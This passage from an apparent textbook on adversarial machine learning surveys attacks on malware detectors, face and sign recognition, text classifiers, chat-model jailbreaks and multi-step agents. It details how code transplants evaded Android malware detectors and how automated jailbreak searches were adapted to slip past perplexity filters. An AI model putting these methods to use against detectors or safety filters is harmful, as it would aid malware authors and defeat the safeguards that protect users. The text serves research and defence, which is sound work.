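The attack could only add code. The software copied working pieces of benign apps into malware, along with whatever each piece needed to fit. It placed the new code behind a condition that is never true, so the code never ran and the malware behaved as before. The team designed the condition so that a program analysing the code would have trouble recognising that it is never true, and checked that one standard code optimiser did not remove the additions. Because the added code never runs, it can fool only detectors that examine an app without running it.

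The search was gradient-driven and had two phases.

1. The team took the 500 features most typical of benign apps and collected up to five pieces of code for each. They put every piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and discarded any piece that looked malicious overall.
2. For each malicious app, they ranked the pieces by how far each would lower the score, ignoring features that the app already had. They selected pieces in that order until the predicted score was low enough, then transplanted all of them at once and tested the result.

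To avoid suspicion, the team let each piece add at most one permission, and none that Android's documentation lists as dangerous. They also installed and started the finished apps on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They describe this as a basic check, since it did not cover everything the apps could do.

The data contained 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. The team trained each detector on about two thirds of the apps and ran the attack only on malware that the detector caught among the rest. One version of the attack required the app only to cross the detector's decision boundary, while the other required a score well within the range of ordinary benign apps.

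| Detector | Score required | Transplants completed without a software error | Evasion among completed apps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DREBIN | Just benign | 89.5% | 100% |
| DREBIN | Clearly benign | 85% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Just benign | 80.4% | 100% |
| Sec-SVM | Clearly benign | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% figures leave out apps on which the transplant software failed. The team reasonably blames bugs in a research prototype, but the failures became more common as the attack became harder. For someone using this software, the third column is the attack success rate, though a criminal with many samples could move on to another app when one failed.

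Sec-SVM was also worse than DREBIN at catching unaltered malware. It detected 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set (69%), while DREBIN detected 5,330 (90%). The test set attack would therefore need about three tries on average against Sec-SVM and about ten against DREBIN.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, as its designers intended. But one transplant can add many features at once, so this did not require a comparable increase in changes to the program. The versions that evaded Sec-SVM differed little from those that evaded DREBIN on general measures of the apps, and most versions stayed within the range covering 99.7% of benign apps. The team concludes that counting changed features had overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness.

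The slowest step of the attack, inserting the code, usually took less than 100 seconds per app and never more than about 33 minutes.

Those results are old, but the 2025 version leads to a similar conclusion. Cortellazzi and colleagues again evaded a leading malware classifier and its hardened version, and report that this took a few minutes per app on average. The 150,000 apps they used were older, from 2016 and 2018. They also tested adversarial training as a defence. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) had said that its ability to strengthen malware detectors without harming their ordinary performance was under-explored.

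Another defence relies on the attacker only being able to add to a program. In a monotonic classifier, adding a feature can never lower the malware score, so transplanting benign code into malware is useless. According to the 2020 version, such classifiers had many false alarms on Windows programs and reduced detection by an average of 13%. An attacker could also do the reverse and put a small amount of malicious code into a benign app. The team had not tried this because it would have needed a collection of apps with the malicious lines marked.

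## Attacks carried out with physical objects

A malware author delivers the exact file that the detector reads, but someone attacking through a camera can change only what is in front of it. The light, distance, angle and lens then affect the image that reaches the model, which can destroy an attack that relies on small pixel changes. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled a face recognition network every time when they could edit every pixel of a face in a digital photograph, with an average change of 1.7 per pixel (presumably out of 255). Printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, which would swamp such a change.

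### Physical limits as parts of a formula

Attackers deal with this by building the physical limits into the search. For an attacker who wants the label t, the search looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

E[ L(f, v(x + M·δ), t) ] + λ‖M·δ‖ + κ₁ TV(M·δ) + κ₂ NPS(M·δ)

Here x is the surface of the original object, v is a set of viewing conditions that turns the object into a photograph, and E is the average over many such conditions. The numbers λ, κ₁ and κ₂ weight the penalties.

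| Physical limit | Part of the formula |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker can reach only part of the scene | The mask, M |
| Angle, distance and light vary | The average over v |
| A large change is easier to notice | The size penalty, ‖M·δ‖ |
| Cameras lose abrupt changes of colour | The smoothness penalty, TV |
| Printers cannot print every colour | The printability penalty, NPS |

The formula combines two published ones. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) used no smoothness penalty. Sharif and colleagues used no size penalty because they changed only a pair of eyeglass frames.

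The mask is a grid with a 1 wherever the attacker can make a change and a 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by it erases any change outside the sticker, including changes to background the attacker can't control, such as the sky behind a road sign. To choose where to put their stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first let the attack change the whole sign under an L1 penalty, to find the places where the classifier is most sensitive. They then drew sticker shapes over those places and ran the search again with an L2 penalty.

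The smoothness penalty is called total variation. For each pixel, it takes the difference from the pixel below and the difference from the pixel to the right, and combines them as a straight-line distance:

TV(δ) = Σ √( (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)² )

A patch of one colour scores zero, while a chequerboard of zeros and ones scores about 1.41 per pixel. Smooth patterns also look more natural.

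The printability penalty, or non-printability score, takes each colour in a pattern, multiplies its distances from all the colours the printer can produce, and adds up the results. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A grey of 0.5 scores zero because one of its distances is zero. A grey of 0.6 scores 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008, and pure white scores 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08. To find out which colours their printer could produce, Sharif and colleagues printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 colours. The printer also made consistent colour errors, so they recorded how each requested colour printed and requested whichever one printed closest to the colour they wanted.

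The perturbation can't extend outside the mask, but it can still violate the penalised constraints, as in CPGD, if the gain outweighs the penalty. The attacker may therefore find out only after printing that the printer can't reproduce a colour.

### Expectation over transformation

Averaging over viewing conditions is the most important part of the formula. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named the method expectation over transformation. In their version, the attacker looks for an object x′ that maximises

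E[ log P(t | v(x′)) ] subject to E[ d(v(x′), v(x)) ] < ε

where P is the probability that the classifier gives to the target label and d is a distance between images. The limit applies to the photographs, because a change to an object's surface matters only as far as it shows up in them.

At each step, the attack samples a random batch of viewing conditions, renders the object under each, and changes the pattern in the direction that most improves the attack on average across the batch. For solid objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 rendered views. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel in a view is a weighted sum of the colors at points on the object's surface, plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

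A search that minimizes average loss over viewpoints can select a sticker that succeeds less often. Suppose there are two labels, and one sticker gives the wrong label a probability of 60% from nine viewpoints out of ten and 0.1% from the tenth. It works from nine of the ten viewpoints, and its average loss is about 1.15. Another sticker gives the wrong label a probability of 40% from every viewpoint, so it never works, but its average loss is only 0.92. An attacker should therefore choose between finished patterns by counting successes over fresh viewing conditions, which is how Athalye and colleagues tested theirs.

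*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* describes an attack that changes an object's surface so that a classifier gives the object a label chosen by the attacker. In simulation, the attack was tried on ten objects with 20 target labels each, and the classifier returned the target in 83.4% of random views on average. The paper also tests a 3D-printed turtle and a 3D-printed baseball, using 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten. The attacker controlled the entire surface of each object, which is a much larger action space than a few stickers.

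Nobody can list every condition in which an object will be photographed, so Athalye and colleagues approximated them with random poses, lighting, camera noise and printing errors. Eykholt and colleagues also used photographs of real signs to capture conditions that the simulation might have missed. Covering a wider range of conditions usually requires a larger perturbation, which may make the object more conspicuous.

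### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

Sharif and colleagues printed their frames on glossy paper for about $0.22 a pair and stuck them to real glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. To make the pattern work despite small movements, they optimised it over many photographs of the wearer and shifted and rotated the frames slightly at each step. Three of the researchers wore the frames to test them against two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The table gives the percentage of photographs in which each attack worked. In the last column, an attack counted as working only if the network's confidence also passed a threshold of the kind an operator might set.

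| Wearer | Network | Avoided recognition | Passed as an assigned person | Passed with a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 people | 100 | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| B | 10 people | 97.2 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| C | 10 people | 80.0 | 16.1 | 0 |
| A | 143 people | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 143 people | 100 | 16.2 | 0 |
| C | 143 people | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Avoiding recognition was much easier than passing as a particular person. Wearer C needed larger frames against the smaller network, covering 10% of the image, perhaps because he was the only wearer with glasses on in that network's training photographs. These tests all took place at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows. Sharif and colleagues also attacked the commercial service Face++ and succeeded in all four impersonations they tried, but only by editing digital images.

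Eykholt and colleagues tested altered stop signs in harder conditions. They photographed the signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also drove towards the signs at up to 20 miles an hour while recording on a phone, and classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier returned the chosen speed limit in a view where it correctly classified the unaltered sign.

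| Change to the stop sign | Training signs | Success when stationary | Success when driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poster covering the sign, with subtle changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers in the shape of graffiti words | American | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | Mostly German | 80% | 87.5% |

Both studies are dated, and both gave the attacker full knowledge of networks the researchers had trained themselves. Eykholt and colleagues also cropped each photograph by hand so that the sign filled it. With looser, partly random cropping, the stickers produced the chosen label in 70% of cases on the first network and 60% on the second.

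A car first needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickers did not fool standard detectors. Eykholt and colleagues responded with an improved version that fooled one.

### What happened in production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the largest test on commercial products. It tried published attacks on four production car models, in 30 combinations of attack and car function. Twenty-eight had no effect, and the average success rate was 6.67%, compared with 51.6% in the original papers. But the method of Eykholt and colleagues defeated one car's stop sign function every time, so a low average is weak evidence that any particular car is safe.

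One reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the detector in every frame until the car has passed, while a single detection may be enough to fake one. Suppose the car records 30 independent frames on its approach. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames then succeeds in 21% of approaches (0.95³⁰), while a fake sign that works in 5% of frames succeeds in 79%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real difference is probably smaller.

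Memory also changes how to interpret the older results. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote over its frames, and stickers that work in 84.8% of frames would easily be enough to decide that vote. But the stickers would fail against a car with a memory if any of the other frames produced the label "stop".

Fake signs have done better. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that a car's sign recognition system classifies as a stop sign or a speed limit. They prepared the pictures on models they knew fully, then tested them on cars from two leading brands without knowing anything about the cars' software. The attack succeeded 97% of the time, with ten runs per scenario. Memory can't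 fully explain this, because older fake-sign attacks never triggered an emergency stop in their simulator, while the new one always did.

These pictures are restricted in what they can mean to people. In a survey by Ma and colleagues, 68% of participants identified pictures from an earlier method as traffic signs, often because the generator had left in the word "STOP", so a car that brakes for such a picture classifies it much as a person would.

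Many recent physical tests still use setups that are far from a finished product. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports a test in which researchers drove at about 7 km/h towards a person holding a printed patch, using a phone as the camera. The detector missed the person completely, but detected them with over 90% confidence when they held blank paper. Missed detections do not necessarily change how a car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that made more than 70% of detections fail could still have no effect on the vehicle when the test included tracking, planning and control.

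### Knocking over the sign

Gilmer and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the stop sign studies. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. None of this requires knowledge of machine learning, and a fallen sign fools the classifier from every angle and in any light. They make a similar point about the eyeglass frames. An attacker who has to get past both a camera and a guard would rather wear a good prosthetic disguise, which could fool both, than glasses that fool only the camera.

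The best replies describe attackers for whom the crude action would fail, some of whom need deniability. Sharif and colleagues imagine a shopper who doesn't want to be tracked and who can blame the software if it fails to recognise her, which would be difficult if she wore a mask. Ma and colleagues point out that a picture resembling an advertisement breaks no traffic rules and can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van.

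Some attackers need the attack to keep working. Any driver can report a fallen sign, so a subtler attack may last longer. Karame (2026) describes projecting a pattern onto a traffic sign with an infrared torch. Cameras can detect the pattern, but people can't see it. The attacker can presumably switch off the torch and leave no trace. A driver who wants to avoid surveillance every day also needs a durable attack. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports an attempt to confuse the cameras of Flock, a surveillance company. The evidence that it worked is weak, since Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (2026) attributes that claim to the project's creator.

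A third group of attackers wants a particular effect. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), researchers steered a test vehicle by changing the pattern on a phone screen in front of it, a kind of control that an attacker cannot get by damaging road signs. The vehicle had been instructed to go straight. In one of the two test settings, the pattern for "right" turned the steering by 10 degrees on average, and the pattern for "straight" brought it back to 0.2 degrees.

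These replies do little to justify the original stop sign scenario. The stickers are large and plainly visible, even if they pass for graffiti, and an attacker who only wants a crash gains nothing by leaving human drivers unaffected. Plain fake signs are also a simpler alternative to disguised pictures. Gilmer and colleagues found many shops selling T-shirts with speed limits printed on them, so a disguised picture is worth the trouble only where a plain fake would get someone caught or be taken down.

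An action space for a security test should therefore start from the attacker's goal and include every practical way of reaching it. The attacker's effort is

min of c(a) over all actions a that reach the goal

where c(a) covers work, skill and the risk of getting caught. If designing stickers takes a week and knocking over the sign takes a minute, a defence that makes stickers ten times harder leaves the attacker's effort at one minute. The defence helps only if stickers are the easiest option for some attacker, so a study of stickers should say who that attacker is.

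A list of actions organized by goal also includes some that don't involve signs. Black and white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge its distance from an obstacle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) describes printed commands that influence driving models able to read, but do not yet affect the cars on the road. An attacker who can reach the car can also put a sticker on the camera lens, as in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), without changing the objects in front of it.

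Crude actions are a useful test for designers because their effects also occur by accident. Gilmer and colleagues note that stop signs blow over in the wind and some junctions lack a sign they should have, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. A car that handles a missing sign safely is also protected when stickers hide the sign. It would still need some way to recognise that a sign it detects may be false, such as a 5 km/h limit on a motorway.

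## Attacks on systems that read text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker, but text is a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, so the smallest possible change adds, removes or replaces a whole symbol, as in changing "film" to "films". A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, and the gradient shows how changing that vector would affect the loss. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a vector that doesn't match any token. The attacker has to switch to another token's vector, which may be too far away for the gradient to predict the effect reliably.

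Most changes to text are also visible. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts, unlike two images, can always be told apart. The invisible characters that Boucher and colleagues inserted are an exception. Other attacks on text can't require changes to be invisible, so they need a different rule for what may change.

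### Candidates and filters

Researchers usually build the permitted set in two steps. They choose a kind of edit, which determines a set of candidates S(x), and then discard the candidates that fail certain tests:

U(x) = { x′ in S(x) : Cᵢ(x, x′) = 1 for every filter i }

Each filter Cᵢ returns 1 if a change is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The attacker may misspell, replace, add or delete words, or paraphrase the whole text. Word replacements alone produce too many candidates to test one by one. A 20-word review with ten possible substitutes for each word has 11²⁰ versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰.

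Morris and colleagues sort the filters into four groups, which concern meaning, grammar, overlap with the original, and whether a reader would suspect an alteration. The attacker's situation decides which apply. Someone disguising a plagiarised paper needs correct grammar, while someone sharing a pirated document can leave noticeable changes because the people who download it don't mind them.

One film review in their experiments reads "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". Suppose an attacker may replace "affair" with "affairs" or "matter", "hardly" with "barely" or "just", and "memorable" with "memorably" or "notable". Each word then has three options, including the original, so the attacker can choose from 27 texts.

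| Filter added | What it removes | Texts left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 27 |
| Meaning | "just", because "just memorable" is kinder than "hardly memorable" | 18 |
| Grammar | "affairs" after "a", and "memorably" | 8 |
| Fluency | "matter", an odd word for a film | 4 |
| Overlap: at most one word changed | "barely notable" | 3 |

One of the last three is the original, so the attacker has two altered reviews to try. In the real experiment, an attack with loose filters changed "hardly" to "just", and the classifier's prediction went from negative with 83.9% confidence to positive with 99.8% confidence. The new prediction was arguably correct, since "just memorable" could be faint praise. With stricter filters, the attack found no version that changed the prediction.

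People can't check every candidate during a search, so programs stand in for them. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes two stages of such checks, with limits on each individual change followed by a limit on the distance between the whole texts. A common measure for both is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors that represent words or texts. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For vectors u and v of length 1,

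‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 is the same as setting an L2 limit of about 0.45. The filter is therefore a norm ball, but one drawn around a word's vector, and the attacker may use only the few points inside it that belong to real words.

The models that compute these vectors make mistakes, as learned measures of image similarity do. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes testing filters by attacking them directly.

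### Two published attacks under stricter filters

Morris and colleagues re-examined two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, whose designers claimed the substitutions preserved meaning and grammar. TextFooler ranks words by their importance to the classifier and replaces them one at a time. GeneticAttack uses an evolutionary search, like MOEVA.

Readers often disagreed with the designers that the changes preserved the original meaning. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack. Morris and colleagues consider 4, "agree", the minimum acceptable rating. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. In 3,115 altered texts, the checker found "a" or "an" with a plural word 294 times, compared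 with 20 times in the originals.

They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. To set the thresholds, they showed people pairs of words and pairs of passages with different levels of similarity, and found the level at which people agreed, on average, that the meaning was preserved. This raised the minimum similarity for words from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9, and set the minimum for whole texts at 0.98. They also rejected any change that added an error the grammar checker could find. They attacked BERT, a 2018 language model that they had trained further for each task.

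| Data set | Meaning rating before → after | Attack success rate before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | – | 94.5% → 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task, more varied texts) | – | 95.1% → 14.8% |

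People also found the new altered sentences harder to tell from real ones. Their accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, and guessing would give 50%.

The word filter restricted the attack the most. On the single sentences, removing this filter raised the success rate from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the filter on whole texts raised the rate to 28.7% and removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. On the longer IMDB reviews, the attack succeeded 87.1% of the time without the word filter, presumably because changing a few words barely moves the vector of a long text.

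Most of TextFooler's successes therefore depended on changes that people would not accept. BERT may still be vulnerable to acceptable changes, since the attack could only swap words and its search was simple. Under the same strict filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's, but it needed about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27. It also did better under the loose filters. TextFooler's published success rate was higher because its filters were looser than GeneticAttack's.

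### Whether readers notice, and whether it matters

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a larger survey, in which 378 readers judged English reviews of at most 50 words. Some of the reviews had been altered by one of nine word-substitution attacks. Readers thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts and 21.4% of the originals. They gave the correct label, positive or negative, to 71.9% of the attacked texts and 88.8% of the originals. For two of the attacks, they labelled only 55.4% of the texts correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Because there are only two labels, a reader who gives the wrong one agrees with the supposedly fooled classifier, so many of the attacks' apparent successes are doubtful.

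Readers suspected that 86.8% of the attacked texts they found unclear had been altered, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is close to the rate for originals. They knew from the questionnaire that a program had altered some of the texts, so readers without that warning would probably notice less.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of attacked texts with grammatical errors (44.6%) than of those without (73.0%). This may be a mistake. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, the two figures are swapped and readers were more suspicious of texts with errors, as one would expect. The results for individual attacks support this explanation. The attack that appeared to produce the most errors by this measure added the fewest when readers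 also saw the original text, and the attack that appeared to produce the fewest added the most.

The side-by-side question was worded differently and avoids the problem. Readers said 40.6% of the attacked texts introduced errors, while a grammar checker found errors in 17.7%. Morris and colleagues used the same checker in their strict filters, so the examples that passed may still contain errors that a reader would notice.

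Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) argue in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that texts can be more or less suspicious to readers. They cite a review from the data of Morris and colleagues in which "singular" replaced "special". Nine out of ten readers thought a human wrote the altered review, the same number as for the original. Ten readers split evenly on whether a human wrote another, unaltered text. Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict how suspicious a text would seem and added it to existing attacks, which then produced less suspicious texts.

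Some attackers don't need to keep their text fluent or their changes small. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, give the example of someone posting abuse, which readers will understand despite obvious misspellings. They consider fluency and small changes less important than fooling the detector, conveying the message and using few queries, though they accept that spam and fake news work better when fluent.

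One paper's attack uses simple edits such as extra spaces, swapped letters and harmless words added at the end. It got 72.4% of abusive tweets past a detector with about 19 queries each, while TextFooler got 10.4% past with 78. An older attack that also edits characters did better, at 85.4%. But on one collection of spam emails, none of the methods the paper tested succeeded more than 2.2% of the time.

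### Chat models and the loss of the starting point

Companies train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the usual limits on how an attacker may change an input do not apply to jailbreaks. An image classifier's correct answer depends on the image, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack, and researchers must limit the changes to those that keep the cat recognisable. A chat model should never produce certain outputs, whatever the input. The set of inputs an attacker may use is therefore the same for every request and may include any text the user can type.

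The demand that meaning survive now applies to the answer. If the attacker wants the model to carry out request x and submits the prompt x′, the attack succeeds when

J(M(x′), x) = 1

where M(x′) is the model's answer and J is a judge that gives 1 if the answer does what x asked. The prompt x′ need not resemble x at all. The judge is usually another language model, so its mistakes affect the measured success rate. Researchers also have to exclude trivial successes. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat harmful text that the user has supplied.

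### A limit on improbable prompts

With no natural limit, it is hard to compare an attack that adds a string of gibberish to a request with one that rewrites the request in plain English. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, propose a common limit on how improbable a prompt may be. They measure this with an N-gram model, which estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) from the N − 1 tokens before it. They use N = 2, so the model only needs to count pairs:

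P(b | a) = (number of times b follows a) / (number of times a occurs)

The pair counts come from about a trillion tokens of websites, books, scientific papers and computer code. Each count is increased by 1 so that a pair missing from the data does not get a probability of zero.

Perplexity measures how improbable a stretch of text is. For a window of eight tokens, w₁ to w₈, it is

PPL = ( 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇) )^(1/7)

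If each of the seven pairs has a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. If one of them instead has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity rises to 1,000.

To set the threshold, Boreiko and colleagues took ten million windows of genuine text that they had not used for the counts and found the value that 99.9% of them stay below, 38,276. The permitted set is then

U = { x′ : PPL(w) < 38,276 for every window w of eight tokens in x′ }

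This limit is lenient. One strange pair among six ordinary ones cannot break it, because the strange pair would need a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰, and a trillion tokens of data cannot produce one that low. The filter also passed 99.9% of a separate set of ordinary prompts, though these averaged only 30 tokens, and longer prompts have more windows that might fail. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 test requests, the filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German versions, 68.7% of the Finnish and none of the Chinese.

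The threat model also counts the computation that an attack uses, but the experiments report this amount without capping it.

Boreiko and colleagues tested five automated attacks on ten open models, most released in 2023 or 2024 and now well out of date. They first applied the filter to the attacks' existing prompts, then adapted each attack to discard during its search any prompt that failed the filter. The table gives average success rates.

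| Attack | How it searches | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRS | Makes random changes to a string inside a fixed template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Uses gradients to change a string after the request | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a passage placed before the request | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Has another language model rewrite the request | 13% | 13% | 13% |
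| BEAST | Adds tokens that the target model considers likely | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The figure of 1% for GCG is the average of its results on the ten models. The paper prints 9%, apparently by mistake.

The filter made the two strongest attacks look like the two weakest, but the original order returned once the attacks were adapted to it. As with L1 attacks on images, applying the limit only at the end had made the attacks look much weaker than they were. On Llama 2 7B, adaptation cut the median perplexity of the strings from PRS from 12 million to 36,045, just inside the limit.

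PRS was the strongest adapted attack on every model. GCG ranked second, but AutoDAN beat it on some models, by 50% to 30% in one case.

A stricter limit reduces success further but also rejects more of ordinary users' text. With a threshold that only 95% of genuine windows pass, PRS had trouble exceeding 25% success on Llama 2 7B, compared with 63% under the lenient limit.

Earlier researchers had computed perplexity with the target model, and their attacks had mostly failed against such filters. Boreiko and colleagues adapted PRS to this kind of filter too. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, PRS succeeded 62% of the time with either kind of filter, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation when the filter used the model's own perplexity. They conclude that such filters had looked secure because the search took a lot of computation.

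### Attackers who write fluently

None of these five attacks relies on a person to write the prompts. According to Rando and colleagues, in 2025 people were still finding stronger jailbreaks than automated searches did, often through role-play, persuasion or long conversations. Such prompts are already fluent, so a limit on improbable text hardly restricts the people who write them.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested this with an earlier perplexity filter and 3,000 attempts to jailbreak models with fluent text. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 of the attempts succeeded. The filter's designers had warned that it would miss prompts written by people. Real users also seem to write fluent jailbreak attempts. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that the jailbreak attempts in its collection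 were not significantly more complex than normal conversations.

However, not all jailbreaks are fluent text. Some of those tested in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used ciphers such as Morse code. A perplexity limit might stop some of these, but an attacker could switch to a jailbreak written in plain language.

A limit on perplexity is therefore a poor description of what real attackers can do, though it can still be useful in research. Rando and colleagues distinguish work that exposes real security problems from work that tries to understand attacks scientifically. For the second kind, they recommend precise, limited problems, like the norm-ball problems used for images. Boreiko and colleagues defined one such problem by limiting perplexity, and they held five very different automated attacks to the same rules.

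*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also argues for simpler problems but concedes that studying them may widen the gap between research and real threats. Researchers who study only restricted inputs to a single model may miss attacks on the larger system around it, such as instructions planted in a document that an AI agent will read.

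## Attacks on agents over many steps

An agent is a program that acts, observes the result and acts again, such as a game player, a robot's controller or a language model that answers email. An attacker often has several chances to interfere with an agent, and the best move at one step depends on what has happened so far. The attacker therefore chooses a policy, a rule that gives a move for every situation. Even with only three possible moves in each of ten situations, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible policies.

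### Limits on steps, episodes and sequences

An episode is one complete run of the agent, such as a game or a car journey. A threat model can limit each move the attacker makes during an episode, the total of those moves, or their order.

| What the limit covers | Form | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each step | mₜ ∈ U(sₜ) for every t | No camera frame changes by more than 8/255 |
| The whole episode | Σ c(mₜ) ≤ C | The attacker alters at most ten frames |
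| The sequence | m₁, m₂, … obeys a rule | The attacker must find a password before using it |

Here c is the amount of budget a move uses, and C is the attacker's total budget. If only each step is limited, the attacker might as well interfere at every step. A limit on the whole episode makes timing matter. Suppose an attacker may strike once in three steps, and learns just before each step how much damage a strike would do, a random number between 0 and 10. At the last step, the attacker should always strike, for an average damage of 5. At the second step, it should strike only for more than 5, which makes the average damage from that step on 6.25. At the first step, it should therefore strike only for more than 6.25, so it should pass up a strike worth 6 that it would take at the second step.

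Rules about sequences of moves need a record of what the attacker has already done. Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, keep this record with a small state machine in a model of a computer network, where an attacker and a defender take turns. The rule might set a budget, require moves in a certain order, or exclude moves the attacker lacks the capability to make. Their program deletes every attacker move that would break the rule, then works backwards from disastrous outcomes.

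1. Start with every position in which the network is already unsafe.
2. Add each position where the attacker is to move and at least one permitted move leads into the set.
3. Add each position where the defender is to move and every move leads into the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set stops growing.

If the starting position is still outside the set, the defender provably has a strategy that works against every permitted sequence of attacks. The method requires a model with few enough positions to list them all, no chance events, and nothing hidden from either side.

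Hsain and Almuhammadi warn against counting a rule violation by the attacker as a disaster, because an attacker who can eventually break the rule would then win by cheating. Simonetto and colleagues avoided this mistake by giving the attacker no credit for invalid loan records.

A proof of safety covers only the written requirement. All five networks in the experiments met that requirement, but when attacker and defender both learned by playing, one network kept an average of 22.7% of its machines clean, while another with nearly identical structural measurements kept 80.7%.

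### Steering a system towards a chosen state

Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, plan attacks on machines such as self-driving cars, which switch between states like lane keeping, passing, decelerating, parking and stopped. The attacker knows how the states connect and wants the car to reach one of them, such as stopped. In state s, an attempt to force the action a works with probability α(s, a). If it fails, the car behaves as it normally would. The probability that the car moves to state s′ is then

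α(s, a) · [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − α(s, a)) · P₀(s′ | s)

where P₀ describes the car's normal behaviour. Standard methods for sequential decisions can then compute the best policy. An attacker who could force any action would just take the shortest path to the target, and an attacker who needed only one step would have an ordinary adversarial example to find.

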